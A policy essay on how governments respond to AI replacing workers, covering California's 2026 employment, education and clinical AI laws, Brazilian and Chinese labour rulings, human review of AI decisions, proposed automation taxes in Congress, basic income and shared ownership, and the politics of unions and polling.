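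If the packer challenges the decision and she or an official shows that software played a part, the law requires her employer to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue under the law themselves, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped most references to "deactivation", the term delivery and taxi apps use for cutting off a driver, so drivers who work as contractors probably have no protection. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, when he considered its rules overly broad (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025).

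SB 947 does nothing for a packer whose manager buys a robot to do her job, because a person made that decision.

SB 951 deals with this kind of loss only by making employers report it. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that employers did not have to identify layoffs driven by AI. Now, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must state how many jobs the technology is replacing, where they are and which tasks it will take over. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

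The original drafts of SB 951 were much stronger (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). They would have required employers to give 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Employers with more than 100 workers would have had to let displaced staff bid first for other positions.

Lawmakers also dropped a duty to report when AI led an employer to stop hiring for an occupation, and instead ordered a study by January 2028. This was a serious loss, because the American and French research suggests that AI has so far affected hiring more than layoffs. A company with 200 bookkeepers that loses 20 a year and replaces none will have 100 after five years, without sending a notice. Employers also judge for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause, and one that blames falling sales need not mention AI. Even so, the notices should give economists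 some evidence of which tasks machines took over, information that payroll records lack.

### California's laws on teachers and clinicians

AB 2148 adds a single definition to the state's education code that requires public school employees and contractors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. SB 928 requires the same of faculty at California State University, including librarians, counsellors and coaches, and requires each course to have a qualified person as its instructor of record.

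Neither law sets a minimum number of staff. Suppose six lecturers each teach 100 students on an introductory accounting course. Under SB 928, the university may not name an AI system as the instructor. But the law would not stop it from dismissing five of the lecturers, putting the sixth in charge of all 600 students and having AI tutor them and draft their marks. CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026) expressly allows staff to use AI tools when providing services to students.

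AB 2148 was originally much broader. An early version, described in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), would have let teachers refuse to use educational software and required schools to have a quick way to turn it off. It would also have stopped schools and colleges from disciplining staff based on information produced by AI. Lawmakers cut these parts because of concerns about how they would work in practice, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The remaining definition passed both houses with no votes against it. It probably changes little for now, but it would stop a school from one day giving a teacher's job to software.

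AB 1979 forbids hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical task that legally requires a licence. An AI system may therefore read a scan and suggest a diagnosis, but a clinician has to make the actual diagnosis. Clinics may use AI for paperwork, reminders and other communication that needs no professional judgement.

Lawmakers weakened the rule on clinicians' judgement. Earlier wording in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI. The final law requires them to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a clinician "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. A clinic might comply even if its doctors could disagree with the AI but never did. The California Hospital Association had opposed an earlier version. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, its vice president, Farouk (2026), argued that AI tools save lives,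 for example by detecting cancer early.

A companion bill, AB 2575, would have helped clinicians use their judgement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes an amended version that would have barred employers from punishing workers solely for overriding or relying on an AI recommendation. Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe AI, evidently AB 2575. Newsom also vetoed a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

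### Safety, quality or jobs?

Most of these laws have an official purpose other than keeping AI from replacing people. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) cites concerns about the transparency and fairness of automated decisions. For public schools, the Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) gives the purpose as ensuring that students deal with human beings. SB 951 does address replacement, but it aims to inform the public and still allows employers to replace workers.

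Supporters of the clinical law appealed to both patient safety and jobs. Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, said that employers want AI "to replace as many of us as possible" and cut labour costs at the expense of patient safety, according to National Nurses United. If she is right, keeping nurses protects both patients and jobs. But if AI could do some nursing work more safely than nurses, keeping nurses in that work would protect their jobs at the expense of patient safety.

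SB 928 is the most openly intended to prevent replacement. Its first version stated an intent to protect university employees from "the encroachment of artificial intelligence". Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the bill, wanted to prevent AI from replacing faculty, and the unions that sponsored it called it "essential to protect jobs", according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). They had a specific reason to worry because the university had signed a $17 million contract to give everyone on its campuses a version of ChatGPT. Cervantes had already written similar laws for California's community colleges in 2024 and 2025.

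Even here, protecting jobs is only part of the case. In *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, published by her office, Senator Sabrina Cervantes stresses the personal connection between faculty and students, and a union leader says students learn best from human teachers. If careful trials found that students learned more from AI, the claim about learning would fail, but the aim of protecting jobs would remain, and so might the value of human contact. Lawmakers who want a human requirement to survive such a finding would have to defend it as protecting people's work or relationships.

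Two governments can require a person to do the same job for different reasons. New Jersey forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, citing the danger of fire. Brazil has banned self-service pumps since 2000, and the ban's supporters wanted to save attendants' jobs. New Jersey's reason is now weak, because drivers in most countries fill their own tanks without much trouble. Brazil's reason does not depend on how safe the pumps are, but drivers have to pay for an attendant they may not want.

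### Replacement in Brazilian and Chinese law

Brazil's petrol law covers one occupation, but Article 7, clause XXVII of its constitution promises workers protection from automation in general. A worker cannot use the clause to keep her job until Congress passes the statute it calls for. If Congress misses its deadline, the Supremo Tribunal Federal might set a provisional rule itself. In 2007, after Congress had failed for years to regulate strikes by public servants, the court applied the private-sector rules to them. But the court has already rejected limits on technological progress, so a provisional rule would be more likely to support displaced workers than to keep machines out.

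In China, workers have won cases under ordinary employment law. An employer there may dismiss someone, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a technology company had employed a man to collect map data by hand. It switched to automated collection using AI, closed his department and dismissed him on this ground. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not treat the change as an outside event and pass the risk to its employee. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a worker who had refused a lower-paid position after AI took over his tasks.

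These decisions make replacement more expensive without prohibiting it. A lawful dismissal on this ground generally costs one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice that if the employee does not return to work. Suppose a bookkeeper has earned 10,000 yuan a month for ten years. Dismissing her would cost 100,000 yuan if done lawfully and 200,000 if not. If an AI agent saved her employer 100,000 yuan a year, the employer would recover the extra payment in only a year.

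Chinese law also lets employers make larger layoffs after a major technological innovation, provided they first try to change the employees' contracts and follow the required procedure. Published Chinese cases guide later decisions but do not bind other courts as precedents do in England or the United States. Still, the Beijing case comes close to redundancy-based regulation, because its outcome depended on the replacement itself.

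### Deciding or only signing off

Even when a law requires a person to make a decision, a machine may make it in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually become worse at it. An agent may ask its user for permission so often that she stops paying attention to what she approves, which researchers call approval fatigue. She may also have automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. She is more likely to agree with a suggestion if she sees it before forming her own opinion. The agent also produces plans and results faster than she can read them.

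Her skills may fade too. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which some experienced programmers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

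Much of this evidence concerns programmers and other people who use AI in their own work, so it does not directly measure how well legally required reviewers perform. Such reviewers may do worse, because programmers want their programs to work, while an employer who keeps a reviewer only because the law requires one has little reason to give that reviewer much time.

How long a reviewer spends makes a large difference to both jobs and safety. In the imaginary state described earlier, 1,000 bookkeepers prepared 50,000 sets of accounts a year, spending about 40 hours on each. AI agents now prepare all of them and make mistakes in 1 per cent. The law requires a person to approve each set. Suppose a reviewer catches a tenth of the mistakes if she spends 15 minutes on each set, and four fifths if she spends four hours.

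| | 15 minutes per set | Four hours per set |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 6 | 100 |
| Annual pay at $40,000 each | $250,000 | $4 million |
| Mistakes caught, out of 500 | 50 | 400 |
| Mistakes left | 450 | 100 |

The short approval satisfies the law but protects hardly any jobs and misses most mistakes. The long one costs $3.75 million more and catches 350 more mistakes. That is about $10,700 per extra mistake caught, which is worth paying if a typical mistake costs a client $20,000 but not if it costs $1,000. If the agents improved and made only 50 mistakes a year, each extra mistake caught would cost about $107,000. As AI gets better, safety alone therefore justifies fewer people doing the long review, and anyone who wants to keep them needs another reason, such as preserving jobs or human control.

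Courts can refuse to accept that someone who makes a decision in name only is the real decision-maker. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect people. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. SB 947 has a similar safeguard, since its duty to corroborate applies when an employer relies "primarily" on software, even if a manager signs the dismissal letter. But the law does not define "primarily", and employers may dispute its meaning.

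Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and keep their skills in use. Airline pilots already have to show regularly in a simulator that they can handle emergencies, so the law protects their ability to take over as well as their jobs. A rule requiring human auditors could similarly make them prepare some accounts without AI each year. It could also protect them from punishment when they overrule the AI, as AB 2575 would have done for clinicians. Such rules would give people more agency than requiring only their signature, but they would reduce the savings from automation.

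### When the law should require a machine

Keeping a person in charge can also do harm. Lobel argues for what she calls automation rights, a right to demand AI and a duty to use it where it outperforms people. She finds it paradoxical that lawmakers are more likely to insist on human intervention when the stakes are higher, even when evidence suggests that AI would be safer. She wants them to compare people and machines by the same criteria, including accuracy, cost, how easy errors are to trace, and the protection of rights. Her examples include self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and software that finds unfair differences in pay. She attributes some of the resistance to people's preference for the status quo and their distrust of anything artificial.

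The research on oversight partly supports her. A required reviewer who approves almost everything adds cost and delay but very little safety, and could even make results worse by overruling the machine when it is right.

People and AI can also work together. Leaving false alarms aside, suppose 100 patients in a screening programme have cancer. Doctors working alone find 85 of the cases, and AI alone finds 92. If doctors who see the AI's results find 96, the law should require both. If they wrongly overrule the AI so often that they find only 90, giving them the final decision would miss two more cancers than leaving it to the AI. Regulators would need to test all three arrangements, and repeat the tests as the AI improved.

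They would also need skilled people to run those tests. If a law made hospitals use AI for every diagnosis, doctors might lose the ability to notice when it began to fail, for instance because a new scanner produced slightly different images. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors read a random sample of scans unaided.

A further objection applies even if the machine is always more accurate. Lobel's comparison works for one kind of decision at a time. A government could correctly find that machines make fewer mistakes than its tax inspectors, then its police officers, then its election officials, and replace each group in turn. Each step would look reasonable, but afterwards there might be nobody in a position to refuse a ruler's unlawful order. That is a strong reason to keep people in some public roles even if some accuracy is lost, but not to keep bookkeepers or radiologists.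 Lobel wants separate policies for the effects of AI on the labour market, and for most jobs that seems better than making patients or clients accept worse results.

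## Is it better to tax automation and support people than to restrict AI?

For most jobs, taxing the gains from AI and supporting the people it displaces is better than restricting it, because clients can still have accurate accounts and patients can still have better diagnoses. But the taxes that members of Congress have proposed would replace only a small fraction of lost wages if displacement became widespread. Money also would not restore the power people lose when others no longer need them, so some limits on AI in government would still make sense.

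### When firms replace too many workers

Because of taxes, an employer may automate a job even when a person would do it at a lower cost to society. In the United States, employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65 per cent on most wages and nothing comparable on software. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 and an AI agent could do the same work for $42,000. Payroll tax raises the cost of employing her to $43,060, so her employer buys the agent, even though she costs $2,000 less before tax.

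The rest of the tax system also favours automation over labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34 per cent, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* that governments should first remove such biases. He suggests taxing the tokens a firm uses, which are the small units of text or other data that AI models process. He would start with a low rate and raise it gradually, to avoid holding back useful AI.

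Automation can also impose costs on people outside the firm. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each automated task costs the industry $35 in lost sales, but when five equal firms share the market, the one that automates bears only $7 of this. A tax equal to the other $28 would make it take the whole loss into account:

α = (s − ℓ/N − t)/k = ($70 − $7 − $28)/$100 = 35%

Here t is the tax on each automated task, and the firms' combined profits peak when 35 per cent of tasks are automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a basic income would not solve this problem, because each firm would still gain just as much from automating one more task.

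The $28 tax in this example nearly doubles the price of AI, which is $30 per task. A 3 per cent tax would add only 90 cents and reduce automation from 63 per cent of tasks to about 62 per cent. But the right tax would be much lower than $28 if displaced workers soon found other jobs or bought little from the firms that replaced them.

### What Costinot and Werning found about robots

The MIT economists Costinot and Werning (2022) argue in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the effect of robots on pay gaps justifies taxing them. A government would not need the tax for this purpose if it could compensate everyone who loses out without discouraging work. In practice it has to rely on an income tax, which does discourage work.

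Suppose robots lower a welder's pay from $40,000 to $36,000 and raise an engineer's from $100,000 to $104,000. The government could tax the engineer more and give the money to the welder, but the engineer would then have less reason to earn more. A tax on robots limits how much the pay gap grows, but it also reduces output. Costinot and Werning derive formulas for the best balance between these effects. To use them, a government mainly needs to know how robots affect wages at different levels of pay, and it does not need a detailed model of the economy.

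*Should we tax robots?*, from the MIT Department of Economics, summarises a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that each additional robot per 1,000 US workers between 1990 and 2007 reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. Using evidence of this kind, Costinot and Werning estimate that the best tax would be between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a robot worth $100,000.

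The best tax may even shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows, because it depends on how one more robot affects wages, and that effect can weaken while the total effect of all robots increases. Costinot and Werning also show that a government should welcome better technology even if its taxes cannot compensate everyone who loses from it. This supports a modest tax over a ban, at least where incomes are the only concern, but their model does not cover political power.

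AI may affect pay differently from factory robots. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research institute RAND, Wenger (2026) expects AI to hit highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers hardest. That might narrow pay gaps between workers, which would weaken or even reverse this argument for a tax. Much of the gain from AI would probably go to shareholders, and a government can reach them more directly by taxing profits or wealth.

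### The bills before Congress

Three Democrats introduced or drafted the most detailed plans of 2026, none of which has become law.

| Plan | Tax | Support for workers | Link to unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Grants for public-interest jobs and training | Tax rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5% |
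| Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, and paid routes into new careers | People claim when they lose a job |
| Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | None | At least 26 weeks of benefits, and help with retraining | Benefits last up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% |
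| Wyden's data centre tax | A low single-digit percentage of data centres' receipts | Aid for people whom AI harms, as a priority | None |

Representative Greg Casar introduced his bill on 6 August. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from AI services but processes tokens worth $2 billion, because it gives many away. The tax would be $30 million based on revenue and $40 million based on tokens, so the company would pay $40 million.

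Different rules apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This bases regulation directly on redundancy, since a company that used the same model only to help its existing staff would owe nothing. Tax inspectors would have to distinguish between these uses, which would be difficult if a company stopped hiring.

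Under PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the tax rates depend on a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. A recession unrelated to AI would therefore raise the tax. The bill could also reduce its own funding, because people in the jobs it pays for would count as employed. In a labour force of 170 million, 3.4 million such jobs could lower unemployment by two percentage points, which would lower the tax rate.

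Senator Mark Kelly introduced his bill in September. Its fund would start with $30 billion of public money, which the new taxes would repay over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). A bookkeeper earning $40,000 a year who lost her job would receive $15,000 over 26 weeks. If the fund had to cover these benefits in full, $30 billion would cover two million such claims. The bill would also fund paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgement, trust and physical presence.

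Most of the benefits in Senator Ron Wyden's bill would not depend on whether AI caused a job loss. Anyone who qualifies for unemployment insurance would receive the improved benefits, and only the "Transition Wages" programme for retraining is reserved for workers displaced by AI. A jobseeker's allowance would help people who fall outside ordinary insurance, such as gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The allowance might also help young people who cannot find a first job, among whom AI's effects have been easiest to see.

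Unemployment insurance supports people until they find other work. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies. If AGI also took the jobs people would move to, 52 weeks of benefits would only delay their loss of income.

Wyden's other proposal would tax companies that operate data centres and end several of their tax breaks. Some companies use their own data centres, so they have no sales to tax. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would assign the largest of them a minimum sales figure based on their costs plus a normal profit. If a centre cost $800 million a year and the assumed profit were 25 per cent of that, the government would treat it as having $1 billion in sales. The owner would pay $20 million at a tax rate of 2 per cent.

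### How far the money would go

Suppose AI companies have $100 billion of taxable revenue a year. A 3 per cent tax would raise $3 billion, or $3,000 for each of a million displaced workers. If they used to earn $40,000 a year, that would replace 7.5 per cent of their pay.

| AI revenue | Raised by a 3% tax | For each of 1 million displaced workers | For each of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $3,000 | $300 |
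| $1.33 trillion | $40 billion | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| $13.3 trillion | $400 billion | $400,000 | $40,000 |

AI revenue would have to grow more than thirteenfold to replace the wages of a million people. If it doubled every year, that would take less than four years, but the number of displaced workers would probably grow too. Replacing the wages of ten million would require $13.3 trillion in AI revenue, more than 40 per cent of what the US economy now produces in a year.

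A tax on AI revenue is a poor way to replace lost wages because employers buy AI to save on wages. If an agent that costs $10,000 replaces a bookkeeper paid $40,000, a 3 per cent tax on the vendor's revenue raises $300. Even taking all of that revenue would cover only a quarter of the bookkeeper's wage. The other $30,000 goes to the employer as profit or to clients as lower fees, so the government would also need to tax profits or consumption to replace the full wage.

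It would also have to replace the taxes that she and her employer no longer paid. Payroll taxes alone came to $6,120 a year, about twenty times what the AI tax raises. Wenger reports that taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over the next 15 years. If revenue from those taxes fell in proportion to hours worked, the federal government would lose about 7 to 10 per cent of its revenue. It would lose more if well-paid workers lost the most hours, and less if displaced workers found other jobs.

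### Would such taxes hold back useful investment?

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing taxes before they have settled what the taxes are for. The purpose matters because a tax that succeeds in discouraging companies from replacing people raises little money, so a tax meant to raise money works best if companies keep buying AI.

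Casar wants his tax to do both, but a 3 per cent rate would do little to save jobs. It would change an employer's decision only if AI were less than about 3 per cent cheaper than the worker. If a bookkeeper costs $40,000, the tax would save her job only if the agent cost more than about $38,800. The jobs it saved would at least be the right ones, because replacing a worker with an agent that costs almost as much hurts her a great deal and benefits others very little.

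A tax on revenue can also stop investments that would have been worthwhile. Suppose a company spends $100 on computers and earns $110 from them a year later, a return of 10 per cent. A 3 per cent tax on revenue takes $3.30 and cuts the return to 6.7 per cent, so the company may not invest. Under a 20 per cent profits tax that let it deduct the full $100 at once, the company would save $20 in tax on its other profits and later pay $22 on the $110. It would in effect invest $80 and receive $88, still a return of 10 per cent.

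Several critics of a special AI tax would rather tax profits or other income from capital. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that Patel and Gordon expect a special AI tax to slow adoption and perhaps raise too little to ease the national debt. They would instead tax capital more heavily in general. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would stop owners of AI data centres from deducting investments immediately. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05 per cent. In a $30 trillion economy, 0.05 per cent is $15 billion a year, so even a much smaller loss could exceed the roughly $3 billion a year the bill would raise.

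Companies might also build data centres abroad. Wyden's staff would tax data centres in space that serve American customers, but in August they had not decided what to do about those in other countries. A tax on AI sales to American customers would be harder to avoid than a tax on data centres in the United States, if it also covered foreign sellers.

These costs are real, but a ban would impose larger ones. If a company can save $30,000 by using an AI agent, it will pay a $300 tax to use it, but under a ban it would lose the whole saving.

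### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could instead try to influence what kind of AI companies build. Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" argues that AI designed to imitate people makes them easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. They may then be trapped, because they are too weak to change course. AI that lets people do new things keeps their labour valuable and could also create more wealth. As an illustration, Brynjolfsson imagined that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work. They would have had plenty of pots, tunics and leisure, but no modern medicine or aircraft.

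In *Can we have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and machines more equally and funding research on tools that complement workers. They also wanted the government to employ AI experts to advise schools and hospitals on which tools to buy.

Klinova and Bell, in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, would require AI companies to measure and publish how many jobs their products create, eliminate, improve or worsen. Regulators could then reward products that complement workers and tax those that cut labour costs without making the economy much more productive. Klinova and Bell think redistribution alone would fail, partly because such "so-so" automation leaves little to redistribute. If an AI agent that costs $38,000 replaces a bookkeeper paid $40,000, she loses $40,000 and the government can tax a saving of only $2,000. Redistribution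 also tends to stop at national borders, so a call centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American company's AI and receive nothing from American taxpayers.

But a developer cannot always tell whether its product will complement workers or replace them. One accountancy office may use a general AI model to advise more clients, while another uses the same model to replace half its staff. Targets would therefore work better for specialised products, such as software that helps nurses notice early signs of infection. They would become less useful as AI approached AGI, because a system that could do the whole job would be a substitute whatever its developer intended.

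A government can also pay employers to keep people. In 2024, California's Senate passed a bill to give news organisations a tax credit for employing journalists, funded by a new charge on the largest technology platforms, but the bill never became law. New York created a similar credit that year, worth half of the first $50,000 of a journalist's pay. A reporter on $50,000 then costs her newspaper $25,000, so replacing her with an AI system would save money only if the system cost less than that.

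Such credits are expensive for each job they save, because employers also claim them for people they would have kept anyway. If a newspaper has ten reporters on $50,000 and would otherwise have dismissed one, a credit of $25,000 for each reporter means the state pays $250,000 to save one job. This may still be worthwhile for journalism, since people who never buy a newspaper benefit when reporters expose corruption. Very few people benefit from a bookkeeper's work without paying for it.

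### What basic income, shares and jobs would restore

People who lose their work may lose income, bargaining power and purpose, and no single policy restores all of these.

| | Income | Bargaining power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The same amount for everyone, however much they lost | People can refuse bad jobs but have no new hold over the government | Free time, but no role |
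| Shares in AI capital | Little at first, but more if profits grow | Votes in companies, if people hold the shares themselves | Very little |
| Job guarantee | A wage for those who take a job | Private employers have to offer something better, but the state becomes a major employer | A role, as long as the work needs a person |

Basic income is the simplest form of support, but paying everyone is expensive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI replaced human labour, governments would need a basic income and a wealth tax to limit inequality and keep people able to buy what AI produced. Paying 270 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, well over half of current federal revenue. A 3 per cent tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would give each of them about $11.

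If the public owned shares in AI companies, those shares could become more valuable as AI replaced more work, and Congress would not need to keep raising a tax. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on AI companies with sales above $200 million a year, paid in shares that would give the public half of each company (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). If the public's half were worth $2 trillion and paid out 4 per cent a year, each adult would receive about $300 a year, though that could grow a great deal. But if competition made AI cheap, most of the gains would go to the businesses that used it and to their customers, so a fund that owned shares across the whole economy would be safer. Investors might also fear that the government would repeat the tax.

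The shares in Sanders's plan would carry votes, but the government would cast them. Citizens would gain more direct influence if they held shares in their own names, though some would sell, and a few rich buyers might end up with most of the shares.

Public jobs have the best chance of restoring purpose, since paid work did far more than cash for the wellbeing of refugees in Bangladesh. Casar's bill would pay for full-time work in fields such as child care, housing and local news, and would require a person to do the main duties. It awards competitive grants and does not promise everyone a job, so it is not a true job guarantee. If each job cost $60,000, including health insurance, $3 billion would pay for 50,000 jobs. If a million people lost their work, that would be one job for every 20 of them. The jobs would also lose meaning if machines became able to do them better.

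### Depending on whoever pays

Critics reply that all these policies leave people dependent on those who pay. Even a popular universal payment can be cut. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor vetoed about half the sum set aside for the dividend, so each recipient got about $1,000 instead of $2,000. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year.

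Alaskans still received half their dividend, however, and the governor cut it for everyone, so he could not use the cut to punish his critics. A universal payment is safer in this respect than grants that officials award case by case. A government could make it safer still by writing it into the constitution, or by giving people shares that they own outright. A ruler who ignored the courts could still take away the payments or shares, but such a ruler could also take away other property and the vote.

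Restrictions on AI can leave people just as dependent. If an AI agent could do a bookkeeper's work and only the law stops her clients from using it, she depends on lawmakers to keep that law. Part of her wage is then a transfer from her clients instead of from taxpayers. She would also gain little by going on strike, because lawmakers could respond by letting her clients use the agent. A cap on AGI would preserve more of her bargaining power, as long as no existing machine could do her job, but it would also deny everyone AGI's other benefits.

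Soldiers, police officers and election officials are the exception, because they can refuse an unlawful order even if the ruler no longer respects the law. A government that used taxes and transfers to deal with automation in most jobs would still have good reason to keep people in these jobs.

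## Who backs limits on replacement, and could the limits last?

Unions, populists on the left and right, and AI safety campaigners all want to restrain AI, but in different ways. Most unions want a say in how employers use it, while safety campaigners want to stop companies from building systems that nobody can control. American railways and ports have kept limits on replacement for decades because the work could not easily move and customers had few alternatives, neither of which is true of bookkeeping.

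### Who wants what

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants AI regulated but not stopped. Its president, Liz Shuler, calls unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", but says the labour movement is "anti-greed", not anti-technology, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Union leaders want laws against intrusive surveillance, discrimination and "firing by app", as Weykamp (2026) reports in *Punching In*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends giving workers more bargaining power. Workers could use that power to resist replacement, but none of these measures would forbid it.

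Unions also have conflicting interests. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, leaders demanded strict AI rules but opposed the moratorium on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders supports, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Construction unions want to build the data centres. An electrician may earn a good living wiring a building whose computers later replace another union's members, as Bomey (2026) describes in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. Some ordinary members are also pushing back against leaders who embrace AI, Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

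Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, has gone further than most union leaders. On 1 December, she called for an immediate pause on frontier AI that poses potentially catastrophic risks and a ban on AI that improves itself (Weingarten, 2026, *We Must Keep Humans in Control*). She complains that AI companies give too little attention to workers' economic security, but her pause would end once safeguards were verified, whatever had happened to jobs.

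AI has also brought together politicians who agree on little else. Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, appeared at the same Washington summit in September (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both consider unchecked AI dangerous and think the government is acting too slowly. On the left, *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares a federal law that would override state AI rules to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many American workers blame for factory closures.

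Republicans are more divided. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, expected job losses to split Trump's voters, who want secure jobs, from the technology executives in his coalition, who want to build AI as fast as possible. Axios reports that two prominent Republicans, Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley, have since become increasingly critical of AI.

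The leaders of AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions of replacement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (quoted in Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*), but he softened his forecasts in May 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Their companies disagree about regulation. A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that a $125 million political fund is aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes the fund.

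Employers who buy AI have less reason to want limits, since they save on wages. California's hospitals, for example, opposed an early version of the state's rule on clinical AI. Free-market critics think such rules deny customers better services and protect established firms from new rivals.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but pollsters ask about very different things. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in each. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were "more concerned than excited" and 9 per cent "more excited than concerned". Another 37 per cent chose the middle answer, so the wording affects how large the worried group looks.

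In surveys, many people express worry about AI's effects on jobs and about its safety. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read any political message about AI, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what US companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

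Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This does not show support for protecting jobs, since safe AI can still replace people. Party differences also depend on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

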